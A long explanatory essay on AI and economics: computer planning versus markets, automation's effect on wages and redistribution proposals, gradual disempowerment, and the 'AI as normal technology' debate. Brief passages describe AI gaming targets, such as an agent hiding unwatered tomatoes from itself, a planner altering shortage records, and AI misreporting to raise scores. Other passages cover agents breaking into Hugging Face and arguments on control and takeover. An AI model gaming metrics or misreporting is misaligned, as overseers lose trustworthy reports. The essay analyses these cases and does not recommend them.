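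He extrapolated his figure from small test economies, and a plan for every firm and town would be much harder to compute than one for whole industries. Even so, getting accurate data is now a bigger problem than computation, because a faster computer wouldn't help planners find out whether the steelworks really needs 0.5 units of power.

### Can AI get the information?

Planners could learn what households want by tracking their purchases. In a scheme that Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell published in 1993, planners raise the price of any consumer good that runs short and lower the price of any that piles up. They then compare each price with the cost of production. If apples sell for more than they cost to produce, the next plan includes more apples.

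This is very close to an ordinary market. Lange also kept a market for consumer goods, and Mises assumed that people under socialism would swap their rations. The serious dispute is therefore whether planners can do without markets for steel, machinery and land.

For production, the best recent case that AI weakens Hayek's argument comes from Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. They argue that AI can turn know-how into data, for example by learning from recordings of skilled people at work, and that it lets a head office take in far more at once. In their model, a head office is sure to do better by owning all the sites itself if

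λ > (*N* ÷ *K*) × (1 + α × (*N* + 1) ÷ (*N* − 1)),

where *N* is the number of sites and *K* is how many of them the head office can keep track of. Coordination multiplies the value of a local manager's extra effort by λ, and α is the share of that value the manager could produce alone. With 100 sites and α at 0.5, coordination has to triple the value of effort if the head office can follow only 50 sites. If AI lets it follow all 100, a gain of about half is enough.

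The condition applies only if local knowledge can move to the centre. When managers can't pass on what they know, the model implies that the assets are better left with them, as Hayek would expect. The model also takes the value of output as given, whereas Mises was asking how to work out that value without a market.

Some socialists would leave more of the knowledge with the people who have it. ZNetwork's *How to Make a Pencil* proposes that people use computers to plan production, drawing on their own practical knowledge and values. Dapprich and Greenwood similarly suggest that a central computer could send out shadow prices and let local managers respond to them. That would be closer to Lange's model than to a computer giving orders.

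The economist Daron Acemoglu called "AI socialism" "only a superficial critique of Hayek" in a 2023 column for Project Syndicate. Even if AI could do all the market's calculations, he would worry about who controlled it. Stalin had enough information about Ukraine in the early 1930s, and used it to take as much grain as possible while millions starved. Acemoglu's deeper concern is that AI companies are already centralising information within market economies, so governments may have to regulate them to keep decisions decentralised.

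Gmeiner and Harper (2024) conclude in *Artificial intelligence and economic planning* that planning with AI still can't match markets. In an earlier version, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, they concede that AI "seriously undermines" the arguments of Mises and Hayek, but say planners would still need reliable data from every stage of production, a complete ranking of goals, a way to correct waste and room for entrepreneurs.

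### Lies, targets and new products

Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela (2023) think AI makes no fundamental difference. In extracts quoted on the economics blog Conversable Economist, they compare the new proposals to "putting old wine into an irrelevant new bottle". They argue that markets create knowledge as well as collect it, because firms discover their costs and buyers discover their preferences only by making real choices.

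Dapprich and Greenwood reply that a computer can start with every technically possible way of making something and find the ones worth using. This works for methods that somebody has thought of and entered into the computer. It doesn't explain where new methods would come from or why anyone would describe the existing ones honestly.

*AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem* (Zou, 2025) lists more specific difficulties, including dishonest reporting, which the two-good economy can illustrate. Suppose the steelworks manager says that a unit of steel takes 0.6 units of power when it takes 0.5. The computer now plans about 10.2 units of steel and 26.1 of power. The plan still balances and households still get what they wanted, but the steelworks receives about one unit of power more than it needs, which makes its targets easier to meet. The lie can't be detected from the arithmetic.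 In a market, the steelworks would have to pay for the extra power, though its manager would be no more honest.

Planners could check managers' reports by installing meters and comparing one steelworks with another, which would work unless all the managers exaggerated. Effort and quality are much harder to measure. Gmeiner and Harper point out that smartphones already record a lot about what people do and like, and often only the law prevents planners from getting this data. A state that could check everyone's claims would know an enormous amount about their lives.

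Planning by targets also encourages cheating. The 1990 foreword to Mises says that Soviet planners set an enterprise's profit as a percentage of its costs, so a manager could raise profits by spending more. AI might spot such tricks sooner, but it can also use them. The agent that put a bucket over its head to avoid seeing unwatered tomatoes had met its target. If officials judged an AI planner by the number of recorded shortages, it might change the records because that was easier than getting the goods produced.

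The economist Robert Murphy overstated the problem of new products when he argued that planners would have to consider infinitely many possible goods, including holidays on Mars. As Cottrell and colleagues replied, entrepreneurs can't do that either. But planners would still have to let somebody try things that most people think are foolish. About 40% of new consumer products fail, Gmeiner and Harper note, and in a market the waste is limited because firms that keep losing money close. They expect an AI planner to treat an entrepreneur as an error, because it would look for departures from the plan and try to stop them. A socialist economy could give many independent groups resources to experiment with, but it would have to leave those resources out of the plan.

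Someone also has to tell the AI what to aim for. If the goal is to preserve life, it might give a dying patient an expensive cancer drug that adds two or three months. If the goal is to get the most health from each unit of resources, it would treat someone else. Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* quotes the economist Steven Phelan's point that humans "tell the AI what to care about", and more computing power doesn't settle what they should tell it. Gmeiner and Harper think markets put resources to their best use by giving them to the people who value them most. Markets also let people with different goals live together without agreeing on which goals matter most, but what people will pay depends on how much money they have, so a rich person can outbid a poor person who needs something more.

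### What Cybersyn and Walmart can show

Chile's socialist government tried a form of computerised planning in the early 1970s. It hired Stafford Beer, a British expert on control systems, to design a network called Cybersyn. Factories would send production data to planners in an operations room full of screens, according to *Could Artificial Intelligence Finally Make Central Planning Work?* (2026), published by the free-market campaign group FEE. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, the government used the project's telex machines to help keep supplies moving. This suggests that fast reporting helps in an emergency, when everyone in charge agrees on the goal. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project before it had run the economy, so Cybersyn can't show whether computers could replace prices.

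Large companies provide much more evidence. In the 1980s, headquarters at the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked all its stores to its head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store would stock, according to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig. Some socialists see such systems as a foundation for planning a whole economy. These examples do show that one organisation can direct a huge flow of goods, and that its head office can use computers to gather some of the information that only local shopkeepers used to have.

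But Walmart buys its goods at market prices and loses customers to rivals when it plans badly. Mises wrote in 1920 that the branches of a large company can keep separate accounts only because outside markets set the prices they use. The success of big firms is good evidence that a lot of planning can work inside a market economy, where Zou thinks it works best. China's reforms after Mao are further evidence of this. Gmeiner and Harper describe how the state let firms produce for the market once they had met its targets.

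### Would abundance make prices unnecessary?

If everything were as plentiful as air, nobody would need a plan or a price, but full automation wouldn't by itself make things that plentiful. Removing every worker from the two-good economy wouldn't change the plan, because making 10 units of steel would still take 5 units of power. Cheap robots would mostly shift the problem to whatever remained scarce, such as land, energy and computing power. An AI planner would itself use some of that computing power, which could otherwise go to searching for new drugs.

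Planning might become easier if fewer things were scarce. One unit of computing power is much like another, so a single shadow price might be enough for most purposes. Land is harder to plan because every plot has a different location, and the people who want it know things about their own plans that nobody else does. Electricity is somewhere in between because its value varies by time and place.

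Automation could also change who has a reason to lie. If AI systems ran the steelworks, no manager would need to hoard power to protect a job. But an AI system that had learned to pursue high scores might misreport to raise its score, so honest reporting would depend on solving the alignment problem.

A society could also own scarce things in common without abolishing their prices. It could lease public land to the highest bidder and share the rent equally, while giving away goods that cost almost nothing to make. People with similar incomes would then bid against each other, so prices would depend more on what they wanted and less on how rich they were.

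## If machines did most work, who would have income, power and purpose?

AI could change society a great deal even if it never endangers humanity or cures most diseases, because most people live on wages. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods a year and workers earn 60 of them. AI then triples output to 300, but workers' share falls from 60% to 10%. Their income halves to 30, while the income of people who own machines, land and companies rises from 40 to 270.

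The starting point is realistic, since *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts labour's share of US output at around 60% for over a century. The 10% figure is only an illustration. Total pay falls whenever labour's share shrinks by a larger factor than output grows, so if output triples, total pay stays the same when labour's share drops from 60% to 20%.

### When wages rise and when they fall

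Automation can raise or lower wages. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes a race between automation, which takes tasks away from workers, and investment, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable.

Suppose making a product takes five tasks, and the product is worthless if any of them is missing. A firm has 100 workers, 20 on each task, and then machines become able to do four of the five. If machines are plentiful, all 100 workers can move to the fifth task and output can rise fivefold. The firm is now short of workers, so wages rise. If machines are scarce, some workers have to stay on tasks that machines can also do. No firm will pay them more than a machine would cost for the same work, and because workers can switch tasks, this holds down everyone's wage. Once machines can do the fifth task too, no task is left that only workers can do.

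Korinek and Suh simulate economies in which machines become able to do every task within 20 years or five. Growth is up to ten times as fast as usual, but wages collapse. In the five-year version, the collapse starts in year three, as Korinek notes in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). Wages also collapse after a burst of automation that leaves the hardest tasks to people, but they recover once investment catches up. Wages could even keep growing after full automation became possible, if people insisted on human judges and priests and there were enough such jobs.

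Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, also expects labour's share of income to fall to almost nothing, but he is more hopeful about total pay. Computing power would still be limited, so a worker could earn up to what it would cost a computer to do the same job. Pay would be capped at that level while output kept growing with the supply of computers. If a human brain can do the equivalent of 10¹⁸ operations a second, the top of the range he gives, eight billion people can do about 10²⁸. He cites an estimate that computers could eventually reach 10⁵⁴.

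He argues that total pay would still stay above its level before AGI, because a group of workers could always produce things without AI, and a competitive economy would have to pay them at least what they could make that way. If he is right, pay in the example couldn't halve. It would never drop below 60, so labour's share could fall to 10% only after output had grown at least sixfold.

But the group would also need land and energy, and the AI economy might outbid them. Restrepo concedes that the argument fails if such resources are scarce, although he expects AI to help expand their supply. His result also applies to workers as a whole, and he expects individuals to suffer sudden losses when machines learn the last task that only those people could do.

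Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income*, disputes that labour's share will fall and advises governments not to change their tax systems on that assumption. A century of stability in labour's share supports this view, but earlier machines left people with other work to move into. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, study four scenarios for the next 30 years, all milder than machines doing most work, without saying how likely they are. In the most extreme, AI reduces the number of workers by 6% and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. Most people would still have jobs but would get nothing from the growth.

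### Cheques, accounts and a public fund

In the opening example, restoring workers to their old income would take 30 of the owners' 270 units, or about 11%. Tripling that old income, to match the growth in output, would take 150 units, or 56%. The economy could afford either transfer, so the outcome depends largely on who pays and who decides.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposes first slowing job losses. Employers would get tax breaks for keeping staff, and wage insurance would make up the difference when someone had to take a lower-paid job. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he would consider a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. He also suggests universal capital accounts, which would presumably give people investments.

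Musk makes a larger promise with fewer details. In April 2026 he called for a "universal HIGH INCOME" paid in federal cheques, according to Straight Arrow's *Elon Musk wants the government to pay you*. In July he said the Treasury should "issue people checks", but Barrington (2026) points out in *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington* that he gave no amount, eligibility rules or source of funding. At the White House in September he promised everyone better medical care than he gets. When a reporter called back, "Not if they haven't got a job," Musk answered that jobs have always changed, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*.

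In April 2026, OpenAI released *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of proposals it describes as "intentionally early and exploratory". The main one is a public wealth fund that would give every American a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund would invest in AI firms and other businesses, according to corsummit's *OpenAI proposes robot taxes wealth fund four day work week*. The proposals also include trials of a four-day week with no loss of pay, according to The Decoder.

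| | What people would get | Who would pay | Who would control it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Wage insurance, then perhaps a basic income or capital accounts | AI companies, or investors through a higher capital gains tax | Government, though people might own the accounts |
| Musk | Large federal cheques | He names no tax | The Treasury |
| OpenAI | Dividends from a public fund and a stronger safety net | AI companies in part, plus taxes on profits, capital gains and automated labour | National managers of the fund |

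Altman has also suggested sharing out AI itself. In an example that Straight Arrow describes, AI companies produce 20 quintillion tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models process) a year. Of these, 60% goes to the market and the rest is divided equally among eight billion people, which gives each person a billion tokens.

Musk says his cheques wouldn't cause inflation, because robots would produce goods much faster than the government created money. He is partly right, because a growing economy can absorb some new money at stable prices. But if the government's money were worth a fifth of annual output, and output grew by 20% in a year, the government could create new money worth only about 4% of output without pushing up prices. It would have to fund larger cheques through taxes or borrowing.

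Widerquist, a long-standing advocate of basic income, agrees in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* that richer people would have to pay more tax. He considers Musk's plan a basic income under another name. By his estimate, a basic income just large enough to end official poverty in the United States would cost 2.67% of GDP, presumably the net cost after better-off people pay back their share in taxes.

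Critics think anything larger would be ruinously expensive. The economist Sanjeev Sanyal says a high income would "bankrupt any government that attempts it", as quoted in Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses*. Bourne (2026), in *Debatable*, sees little point in debating an unaffordable benefit for job losses that haven't happened. Both are right about today's economy. Dynan and colleagues cite projections that US federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP to 175% in three decades, and estimate that an extra half a percentage point of productivity growth a year would offset only about half of the rise. The objection is much weaker against payments that begin only after AI has made the economy several times larger. OpenAI's paper includes safety nets that would start automatically, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth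 fund* (2026), so no money would be spent on a crisis that never came.

Governments would also have to find new things to tax. About three quarters of US federal revenue comes from labour, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). In the opening example, revenue from wages would halve. Total revenue would still roughly double if all other revenue rose as fast as owners' income. But AI companies that reinvested nearly everything might report little profit to tax.

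Korinek and Lockwood would rely more on taxing consumption, land and monopoly profits, and they like the idea of public funds that invest in AI companies. For now, they oppose taxes on owning robots or computing power, because these would discourage investment. The race described above suggests that such taxes could push wages up or down. Slower automation would protect workers' tasks, but less investment would make the remaining tasks less valuable.

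It is harder to predict how long any of these schemes would last. A government could cut cash payments in its next budget. An investment account is probably safer, because governments find it harder to take property than to cut a benefit. But owning assets doesn't guarantee influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. They also think redistribution creates a new danger, because citizens would depend on the government for their income, whereas governments now depend on working citizens for taxes.

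### When the state no longer needs its people

Kulveit and colleagues base their account of gradual disempowerment on the claim that governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can function without them. States that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

The process starts in companies. A firm that has people check every decision loses business to one that lets a faster AI decide, so firms hand over more and more work. Wages shrink, and the government comes to depend on taxes from AI profits. It then has less reason to educate its citizens or keep them content. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to "rentier states", which depend on income such as oil revenue and can use it to buy the loyalty of elites and the army.

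Machines would replace soldiers and police next. At present, a government is limited in how badly it can treat its people because its soldiers come from among them and may refuse orders. Autonomous weapons would remove this check, and governments could use AI surveillance to stop protests before they grew. AI systems would also draft laws, run government offices and perhaps decide court cases, until people needed an AI to understand the rules they lived under. Elections could continue, but politicians would depend on AI advice, and citizens could no longer put pressure on them by going on strike or refusing to serve.

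Each of these losses makes the others harder to reverse. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend their profits on lobbying, and a country that keeps people in charge may fall behind a rival that doesn't. This could happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked. People might stay rich while losing their say over the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

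The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a state that doesn't need its citizens will ignore them. Most pensioners neither work nor fight, yet politicians in rich democracies are usually careful not to upset them, because they vote, although it also helps that most people expect to be pensioners one day. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, though it was one before it found oil and it still taxes wages. These cases suggest that good institutions can survive when citizens lose one kind of leverage, but it is much less clear that they could survive if citizens lost nearly all of it within a generation.

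*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A war or an economic crisis could interrupt that progress and give people time to change course, but it could also give a government an excuse to take more power.

### Seizing power with obedient machines

Amodei also fears that a government or company could deliberately use AI to seize power. A fully automated drone army might carry out an illegal order that professional soldiers may refuse. A surveillance system could work out the private details of every citizen's life from data that companies already sell. He doesn't think governments or companies can safely have sole control of powerful AI, and he cites the East India Company as a business that took on some of the powers of a state.

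Amodei mainly proposes legal safeguards. He wants courts and legislatures to oversee autonomous weapons, possibly with judges or a legal panel holding an off switch, and he would ban the weapons' use inside the United States. He would also bar the government from buying bulk data on Americans for domestic surveillance, and give anyone facing government action the right to an AI as capable as the one the government uses.

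These rules would give courts some of the power soldiers now have to refuse orders, so they would help against gradual disempowerment too. But a court's off switch only works if engineers build it properly and the people in command can't disable it. Legislators would also have to act while governments still need human workers and soldiers, because voters would have less leverage later.

### Life when nobody needs your work

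Money and votes wouldn't necessarily give people a purpose. Restrepo argues that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, but that with AGI "we would not be missed". Amodei thinks purpose ultimately matters more than income. He is optimistic that people can find it, noting that they still devote their lives to chess, Go and mountaineering although machines can do all of these better.

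In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a world in which technology can achieve almost any result without human effort, so that people lose the practical reasons for much of what they do outside work as well. Nobody would need to exercise if a pill kept them fit, or to study if a machine could put the knowledge into their heads. People would still play chess, because they play it for its own sake. Bostrom thinks life could still be very good, with intense pleasure, rich experiences and goals that people set themselves. Other people could also supply reasons to act, as when a friend wants a present that you made yourself, which no machine can make for you.

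Nobody has lived in such a world, but some people have lived without work. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time, yet they borrowed fewer library books and took less part in public life. They were also very poor, so the study can't show how much of this decline came from idleness.

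Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb reported in 2014 that unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although retirement didn't give them a job or more free time. The main change was that nobody expected them to work any more. This suggests that shame causes much of the misery of unemployment, and the shame might fade if hardly anyone had a job.

Heirs are a closer match for people with a guaranteed high income. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, David Joulfaian and Harvey Rosen found in 1993 that Americans who inherited more than about $150,000 were roughly four times as likely to leave the workforce as those who inherited less than $25,000. Many people evidently stop working when they can afford to, but the study doesn't show whether stopping made them happier. Retired people can look back on a career, and heirs can take a job if they get bored. A 20-year-old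 whom no employer would ever need could do neither, and this evidence doesn't show how that person would fare.

### Comfort without control

Suppose the country in the opening example gives all its citizens a generous income and excellent medical care. If the citizens own the fund that pays them, can vote out its managers and can rely on the courts to restrain the army, the result is close to what Musk and Altman promise. If a ruler with an obedient drone army pays the same income, people are just as rich, but only as long as the ruler wants them to be. Marxists would look first at who owns the machines, but a state could own them on everyone's behalf and still leave most people with no say.

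People who judge a society by living standards might call both versions utopia. But the second would be an existential catastrophe if people could never take back control.

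## Could AI change the world only gradually?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades, even if AI keeps improving quickly, because people don't automatically adopt a machine once it can do a job. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) counts electricity as a normal technology too, so "normal" includes technologies with large effects. The title is also a recommendation that people treat AI as a tool and keep control of it.

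### From a model to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish AI methods from the products that companies build with them, and both from the slow process by which people and institutions adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk for the World Bank, Narayanan gives a language model as an example of a method and an AI code editor as an example of a product. Benchmarks mostly measure methods. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but that is weak evidence that it can prepare a legal filing, which has no single right answer.

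AI adoption is slowest where errors could do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as assessing criminal risk. Most used decades-old statistical techniques. A sepsis prediction tool from the hospital software company Epic shows why caution makes sense. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses doctors had already made.

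AI also learns more slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero mastered chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better driving produces better data, but progress took over two decades because developers had to make each round of driving safe before attempting a larger one. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately in each industry or even each firm.

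### Forty years of electric factories

The main historical example comes from the economic historian Paul David's 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. By 1900, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories. They did not pass half until around 1920, and the big gains in manufacturing productivity came in the following decade.

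In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. Owners stacked the machines on several floors to keep them close to the engine. The first owners to electrify often replaced the steam engine with one big motor but kept the shaft and belts, so they saved little.

The large gains came when each machine got its own electric motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, on a single floor, and stop one without stopping the rest. But this required a new building, new management methods and workers with different training. Few owners would scrap a working factory for that, so the change mostly came when old plants wore out or firms expanded.

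If we count from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, AI is now at the equivalent of 1886 in the history of electricity. The comparison probably overstates how long the changes from AI will take, because electricity needed power stations and wiring first, whereas AI reaches people through computers and phones they already own. Businesses still have to reorganise, but AI might help by writing the new software, drafting the new procedures and training the staff. Electric motors gave factory owners no such help, so the history of electricity can't show how much time this would save.

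### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor respond to fears of a takeover with a separate argument. They say the important question is how much power an AI system has, meaning its ability to change its environment, rather than how intelligent it is. Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the climate because they have better tools and knowledge. AI is another such tool, so they compare AI systems with people who use AI.

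Narayanan and Kapoor expect few real tasks to be like chess, where a person can hardly improve on the machine's choice. If they are right, keeping control of AI becomes fairly ordinary engineering. Companies can audit AI systems, monitor them, build in circuit breakers and give each system access only to what it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect more and more human jobs to consist of directing and supervising AI systems.

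They also doubt that a badly misaligned system would ever be trusted with important decisions, because organisations try new systems on minor work first. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Markets can also punish carelessness. The cautious Waymo pulled ahead in self-driving cars, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

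The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face doesn't fit this argument well. The agents broke into Hugging Face's computers; nobody had given them access after testing them on minor work. Tighter limits on their access might have stopped them, which fits the engineering approach, but people don't always get to decide how much power a system has. The essay also leaves out military AI, because it involves classified capabilities and unusual pressures. That is a large gap, since a government that fears losing a war has a strong reason to skip the slow testing.

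### Resilience or restriction

Most proposals to prevent an AI catastrophe restrict who can build or obtain powerful systems, for example through licences or bans on publishing models. Narayanan and Kapoor call this nonproliferation and argue against it. They say the knowledge needed to build these systems is already widespread, and that as training gets cheaper, enforcement would take more and more surveillance. They also warn that if everyone relied on a few approved models, one flaw could affect everyone, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

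"AI as Normal Technology" favors resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and limit the damage. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so the paper recommends relying on email filters, secure browsers and staff training. For biological weapons, it recommends screening orders for dangerous materials. It admits that some of its proposals, such as releasing models openly, could make a superintelligence harder to control if its view of the future is wrong.

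In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's economic argument but not their view of the dangers. In reply, they stressed that the two arguments are independent (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). Slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from attackers, because attackers have no organisation to retrain. Safety depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and on how well society prepares.

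This is right, but resilience needs hospitals, software companies and governments to change, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect these institutions to change slowly. They also say that adversaries, especially states, can match the leading models within months. If so, defenders may have months to make changes that usually take years. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that governments that neglect resilience may be forced into restrictions that cost more and work less well. Their approach is compatible with a short delay before releasing a dangerous model, and they say that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

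### What the economy shows so far

The best-known low estimate of AI's economic effect is Daron Acemoglu's, from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would change by the average saving on each. AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and he expected companies to find it worthwhile to automate about 23% of those within ten years. Early experiments suggested labour savings of about 27%, or 14.4% of total costs once he counted the costs that aren't wages:

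0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

"The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" estimates that AI would raise productivity by about 0.66% in total over a decade. It multiplies the share of tasks AI could affect by the share of those that companies would automate, and then by the cost savings on the automated tasks. The calculation is sound for modest changes, but its inputs describe the AI of 2023. If AI could affect half of all tasks, companies automated half of those, and costs fell by 30%, the same formula would give 7.5%. The formula also leaves out what AI might add through scientific discoveries.

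Spending on AI has been much easier to see than gains from using it. The Harvard economist Jason Furman found that investment in computing equipment and software made up 4% of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth (Fortune, 2025). He cautioned that the economy would not necessarily have stood still without the boom, because interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries might have grown more.

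If a company spends $100 on foreign chips, investment and imports both rise by $100. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so GDP doesn't change. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) similarly found that the 2025 boom added much more to demand than to GDP growth.

The wider economy looked ordinary in May 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan report that Thompson, in accepting the case for slow change, pointed to average GDP growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect such figures this early. A Federal Reserve (2026) note also describes heavy investment before measurable gains as typical of general-purpose technologies. But someone who expects a sudden jump could predict the same figures. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet it accounted for only 0.5–3.5%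 of work hours. The study behind those numbers estimated a productivity gain of 0.125–0.875%, a quarter of the share of hours.

If the share of hours is 2%, the gain is 0.5%. From there, the share could rise by one percentage point a year, or it could double every year.

| | Gain now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth in use | 0.5% | 0.75% | 1% | 1.5% |
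| Use doubles every year | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 8% |

After a year the two differ by a quarter of a percentage point, which is too little to distinguish from normal fluctuations in productivity. Firms also spend time reorganising before they benefit. The current figures are still evidence against the claim that AI has already transformed the economy.

### The industry that adopts AI fastest

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, the AI Futures Project, argues that the delays in hospitals and factories may not matter for long. It predicts that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within 2–10 years and become so capable that the list of things the paper's opponents say AI can't do will be irrelevant.

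AI research does lack many of the usual delays in adopting new technology. The same company invents the method, builds the tool and uses it. Its staff are enthusiasts, and no regulator has to approve each use. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, which suggests that adoption there is already bringing benefits.

In a 2026 note on Anthropic's chart of how much of its work AI does, Narayanan argues that automating tasks, automating a whole process and speeding up progress are three different things. He says AI now writes nearly all the code at many software companies, but they release new versions only moderately faster and still need human engineers. He expects that people will still have to do the work that falls between tasks and that nobody can specify well enough to hand over to AI.

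The futurist and novelist Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), estimates that the loop would have to be 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself. In a simple version of such a loop, each improvement produces a further improvement *r* times as large, and the total is

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *r*).

If *r* is 0.2, a fifth of what a self-sustaining loop needs, the extra rounds add only 25% to the first improvement. At 0.9 they multiply it by ten, and at 1 or above the total has no limit. Progress could therefore look manageable for a long time and then become self-sustaining after a fairly small rise in *r*. Naam says he could be wrong and that better data are needed.

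A very capable AI might also avoid the delays outside the laboratory. A firm that installed electric motors had to rebuild its factory around them, but an AI that learned on the job as well as a good employee could fit into the existing office. New firms could start with AI staff and take customers from established ones, although they would still need licences to treat patients or argue in court.

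theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole debate comes down to whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, and suggests a method: pay people to record themselves doing a job, then train on the recordings. That would settle where things end up rather than how soon. Recording every kind of work, one occupation at a time, also sounds a lot like the gradual process that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

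More than a billion people already use AI, but that number may overstate how fast it is being adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a September 2025 guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that access is different from use. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. The share of American doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis had risen from 11% to 12% in a year. These figures support the point that a large user count can mislead, but they are weaker evidence that use is still shallow, because they predate the agents of 2026.

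### Predictions that can fail

In November 2025 the two groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They define strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans. They agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that strong AGI in use within ten years would be far from normal. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework would have failed in that case, but they doubt it will happen because they think strong AGI can't be developed in a laboratory alone and needs slow feedback from the real world.

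This means either side could be shown to be wrong. The first two deadlines in the table follow from the authors' own statements. The others are suggested tests that neither side has agreed to.

| Observation | Deadline | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI exists and is in use | November 2035 | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| No self-improvement loop has started | End of 2035 | *AI 2027* authors |
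| Most US hospitals let AI make routine treatment decisions without a person's approval | End of 2030 | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| US labour productivity grows by more than 4% a year, about twice its usual rate, for three years running | End of 2031 | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| AI agents still can't write AI research papers that expert reviewers accept | End of 2028 | *AI 2027* authors |
| AI does nearly all research tasks at leading companies, but models improve no faster than in 2026 | End of 2029 | *AI 2027* authors |

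Some predictions from 2025 can already be checked. Both groups thought AI might match or beat expert humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and by December 2026 it had largely solved many of those that were hard in 2025. They also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In mathematics, that prediction failed more than two years early. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #189* that in October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, using an average of three hours of computing per problem. People chose the problems, and mathematics needs no laboratory, so the prediction could still hold for biology or chemistry.

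Recent evidence also casts doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In *Import AI 462*, Clark (2026) describes a June 2026 study that found AI more persuasive in conversation than the best human experts the researchers could recruit, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity costs money, but people often do it gladly, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to treating donations as a test of self-interest. The study therefore doesn't disprove their exact prediction, but persuasion no longer looks like a skill in which humans are close to the limit.

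*AI 2027* overestimated the speed of AI progress. According to a commenter on the blog Second Thoughts, the forecasters scored their own predictions and found that progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, and that AI's boost to its own development was only 17% of what they had expected by then. METR's November estimate suggests that the boost may have grown since.

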